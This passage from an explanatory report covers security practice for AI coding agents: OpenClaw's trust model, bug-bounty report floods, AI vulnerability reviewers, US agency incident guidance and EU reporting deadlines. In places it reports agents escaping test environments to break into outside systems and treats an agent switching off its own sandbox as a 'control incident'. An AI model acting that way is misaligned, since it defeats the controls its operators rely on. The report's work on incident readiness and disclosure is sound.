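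OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a trust model that states what the software is meant to allow and which boundaries they promise to defend. Under this model, a report that the agent runs commands is invalid because it is designed to do that, but a report that a stranger can make it run commands despite the owner's settings may be valid. The document helps volunteers close bad reports consistently and gives researchers a stated assumption to test.

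OpenClaw's trust model also determines which problems count as flaws. The program is meant for one trusted person per agent, so if an owner lets others use an agent and they misuse its tools, Steinberger calls that a result of the design, not a flaw. He makes a similar objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers had switched off the program's guardrails and sandboxing. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but Akhond and colleagues found that real users also configure the program badly, and Steinberger says companies now run it in production. A report closed as "not a flaw" can still indicate that people misunderstand a trust boundary.

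OpenClaw's policy also excludes reports without a working reproduction, and lets maintainers close later duplicates in favour of the earliest good report. Both rules save time, but the first favours coding errors over design errors. Someone who reads a specification and notices that nobody checks the recipient has found a real flaw, but may not have an attack that demonstrates it. A vendor could accept such reports through a separate channel, so that they don't compete with urgent ones. The counts also depend on the maintainers' judgement, because maintainers decide what "invalid" means, and researchers and vendors often disagree about that.

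A bug bounty pays researchers for valid reports, which influences where they look. It can also attract people who submit anything that sounds plausible. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of reports that lead developer Daniel Stenberg called "death by a thousand slops". These reports referred to real functions in the code but contained nothing exploitable.

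Even after a vendor accepts a report, other developers may wait a long time to learn from it. Anthropic fixed the identifier flaw in its Claude Agent SDK three months before it published the advisory. Such a delay gives customers time to update before attackers learn the details. But developers of other agents who had made the same assumption lost three months in which they could have looked for the flaw, and anyone who studies software updates closely could have noticed the change. Dong and colleagues found variants of flaws across projects, which suggests that such delays do leave other products at risk. A vendor could reduce this risk by privately warning the maintainers of similar products.

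### AI systems as security reviewers

Language models can do part of this work. Dong and colleagues built a system of several AI agents that works out the pattern behind a known vulnerability and looks for it in other projects. It found more than 20 vulnerabilities in 20 repositories. Maintainers have acknowledged 11, and four have CVE numbers so far. A maintainer's acknowledgement is better evidence of a flaw than an alert alone, but an unacknowledged report may just be awaiting a reply.

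Sun and colleagues' VIPER-MCP and Yang and colleagues' automated analysis also produced mostly valid findings. Systems like these seem most reliable when a check outside the model, such as a successful test or a maintainer's reply, confirms the finding.

Without such confirmation, AI can make reviewing harder, because a maintainer may need an afternoon to disprove a convincing report that a model can write in seconds. Steinberger blames OpenClaw's invalid reports partly on AI-written submissions like those that overwhelmed curl and partly on OpenClaw's fame, since finding a flaw in it helps a researcher's career. Steinberger doesn't say how many of the reports a model wrote.

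OpenClaw's maintainers now also use automation. Codex Security, OpenAI's AI reviewer, works with conventional code analysers to catch weak changes before they are merged, and another program sorts incoming issues. OpenClaw's post does not include the number of flaws each tool has found, and Steinberger, who now also runs a team at OpenAI, is not a neutral judge of an OpenAI product. Automated checks on ClawHub, the project's marketplace for add-ons, have produced many false alarms. In one month, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose work the checks had wrongly marked as suspicious.

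There is much less evidence that AI reviewers find design errors. Dong and colleagues' system needs a known flaw, so somebody else has to discover the first example of each kind. VIPER-MCP looks only for coding errors. Aviv and colleagues' comparison is probably the closest test of design review. GPT-5.3 missed a third of the catalogued threats in that comparison, though stronger models may do better.

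A written trust model like OpenClaw's could help AI reviewers as much as human ones, because it records the designer's intent, which the code alone may not show.

### Sharing incidents beyond one company

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. That summer, several leading AI companies had reported that agents left their test environments and broke into outside systems. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as the government's preferred name for AI.

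Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. Organisations should limit each agent's access to what its task needs, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and rehearse their response to incidents. They should also set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. Cline's experience shows that such a channel is useful only if someone answers. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The last three practices are to coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

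NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Near-misses are especially useful for review because they expose a weak assumption before it causes harm.

An incident caused primarily by prompt injection does not count as a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. If an agent in DeepSeek Harness had turned off its own sandbox unprompted, that could have been a control incident. If hostile text had led it to do so, that would have been an ordinary cyberattack. A team that files the two kinds of incident separately could easily miss that the failed assumption and the repair are the same in both cases. The guidance recommends that both people and AI systems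 test the controls, but that AI systems do so only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in "products with digital elements". These include apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), so a coding agent sold as a program in the EU would seem to be covered. The deadlines are set out in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

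| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files one report on a shared platform. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base, to the teams in other countries where the product is available, and to ENISA. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the first team may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, for good security reasons.

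These deadlines would make it hard to leave a report unread for weeks once an attack is known. But the duty to report begins only when a flaw is exploited, and nobody found evidence of exploitation for many of the agent flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including EchoLeak. The reports also go to authorities, not to other developers, who may learn which assumption failed only when the vendor publishes an advisory. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the platform will later accept voluntary reports of other vulnerabilities and near-misses. Open-source software stewards, the organisations that support many of the projects agents are built from, must report from 11 December 2027.

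Public incident collections partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Cline case brings together the company's post-mortem, Khan's account and reports from security companies. Other developers can compare these sources and check whether any of their own agents shares storage with a process that holds publishing credentials.
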